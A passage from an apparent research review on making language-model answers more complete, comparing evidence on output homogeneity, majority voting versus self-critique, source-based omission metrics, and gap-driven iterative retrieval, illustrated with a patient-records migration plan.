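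The similarity extends to open-ended requests. Jiang and others (2025) described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which models from different developers converge on the same ideas. They reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers fell into two main groups, comparing time to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 models and argues that the evidence doesn't establish the broader claim. It points out that answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics tested, and that answers to the same prompt score as similar even when their ideas differ.

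Still, 80.5% of their 750 answers compared time to a river. If plans for moving patient records are similarly uniform, a second model will mostly repeat the training step and the launch date. Less common comparisons, such as a glacier, a candle and a calligrapher, appeared mainly when a model offered several metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 comparisons in the collection, 26 appeared only in answers that gave several.

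This supports the optimists' view of wording, because the models could produce less common ideas and asking for several alternatives might bring them out. Schaeffer and colleagues also report that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. But variety is more useful in a metaphor than in a plan, where a step may be unusual because it's wrong.

### Fresh answers at equal cost

A follow-up question uses computation that could instead produce another answer. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared these two uses with three small Qwen2.5 models and 150 problems from each of two mathematics benchmarks. In one condition, a model criticised and rewrote its answer three times using Self-Refine. In the other, it spent the same number of tokens writing independent answers, and the most common one counted as its final answer.

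Voting among independent answers did better than repeated criticism. On the harder benchmark, the largest model got 66.7% of the problems right with a single answer. After three rounds of criticism with Self-Refine, which used nearly five times as many tokens, it still got 66.7%. Voting among independent answers reached 73.0% with the same number of tokens. Self-Refine's accuracy was the same as a single answer's in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and lower in the sixth. In 36 comparisons that included other methods, no method was reliably better than voting, and voting was reliably better in ten.

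This is good evidence that criticism was a poor use of computation for these models and problems, but it is hard to apply to lists, because voting works when there is one right answer. If the manager collected five plans and only one included the medication and allergy check, a vote would remove that check. Merging the plans would keep it, but also every plan's filler, as happened when Chen and colleagues pooled ten lists of synonyms.

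Song's reviews are a closer comparison because the reviewers had to list problems, and Claude again found more in new conversations, but Song matched the number of reviews rather than tokens. Reber and colleagues' forecasts are also encouraging, because additional runs kept producing new cruxes. A second plan from a new conversation takes about as much compute as a follow-up question, so the manager risks little by asking for one.

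### Comparing the answer with a document

A document changes the task, because the model no longer has to think of what might be missing. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of using source texts to find what an answer left out. Suppose the manager pasted in a guide to moving patient records. The three methods would work as follows:

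- **Statements:** a model splits the guide and the plan into single statements, discards the irrelevant ones, and checks whether each statement from the guide follows from something in the plan.
- **Questions:** a model writes questions such as "Which records need checking?", answers them from the guide and again from the plan, and looks for answers that only the guide provides.
- **Direct request:** a model reads the request, the guide and the plan together, and lists what the plan covers and what it lacks.

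All three then calculate the share of relevant facts that the answer covers. The researchers checked 50 results from each method by hand. The direct request was fully correct in 88% of cases, questions in 66% and statements in 48%. Statements, the most elaborate method, did worst, probably because comparing them in isolation loses their context.

This seems to contradict Fox and colleagues, who found more omissions in clinical notes by listing the facts first and then checking each one. Text length may partly explain the difference. On a second dataset, with long source texts, the question method beat the direct request with three of the five models tested. In a small sample of those results, models given the direct request sometimes failed to recognise that the source and the answer stated the same fact in different words. The direct request's performance also depended more on the choice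 of model. The manager could reasonably just ask what the plan lacks if the guide is short, but it would be safer to go through a long guide in parts.

A follow-up may still be needed when the first prompt includes a document. Dejl and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, each with three relevant web texts, and told them to answer comprehensively. The most complete model covered 71% of the relevant facts as measured by the question method, and 83% as measured by the direct request.

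The comparison assumes that the sources contain everything important, but a general guide wouldn't mention the clinic's customised workflows. The comparison would also count a false claim in the guide as something the plan should have included.

### Searching for what is missing

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system that turns a question into a checklist of the facts needed to answer it, searches for them, lists the remaining gaps and writes new searches to fill them. In one example, the system has to compare the architecture of the building that houses the Mona Lisa with that of the London museum that houses the Rosetta Stone. The first search identifies the Louvre and the British Museum. The system then lists their architectural styles as still missing, and a second search finds them.

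On HotpotQA, allowing a second round raised the F1 score (here, the overlap in words with the correct answer) from 0.398 to 0.447. A third round added nothing on that benchmark. Another language model rated the system's judgments about whether it had found enough as correct between 54% and 83% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Those judgments were least reliable on simple factual questions.

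These gains reflect both noticing a gap and reading the text that fills it. To separate the two, the researchers could have let the system keep searching without a list of gaps, but they deliberately left that test out. They argue that their comparison with Iter-Retgen, an older system that uses its previous answer to search again, serves the same purpose. Iter-Retgen scored 0.370 on HotpotQA, 0.077 below FAIR-RAG. But FAIR-RAG was already 0.028 ahead after one round, before any list of gaps had guided a search, so more than a third of its advantage came from something other than the list.

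In *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effect of wording from that of new information. They trained a small model to ask better search questions and compared it with the untrained version. On MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions often require several searches in sequence, the trained model found 89.5% of the necessary evidence and the untrained one 78.3%. Both made the same number of searches, so the difference came from what they asked.

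The researchers then hid the evidence the trained model had already found, so it couldn't see what was still missing. This lowered its score by between 8 and 9 percentage points on MuSiQue and made no detectable difference on StrategyQA, another benchmark. Replacing its questions with random ones from other tasks lowered the score by 35 points on MuSiQue and 63 on StrategyQA. The MuSiQue figure probably understates the value of a relevant question, because each search returned five of only 20 paragraphs and even a random question would often find something useful. The model could therefore plan most of its useful searches from the original request, and seeing what it still lacked helped less.

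These shares apply to the evidence found, not to the quality of the final answers. When each model decided when to stop, the trained version's answers scored 2.5 points higher on MuSiQue and 0.4 points lower on StrategyQA. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that the answers don't yet reflect the extra evidence. Similarly, the Opus agent found out about the climate summit but barely changed its forecast.
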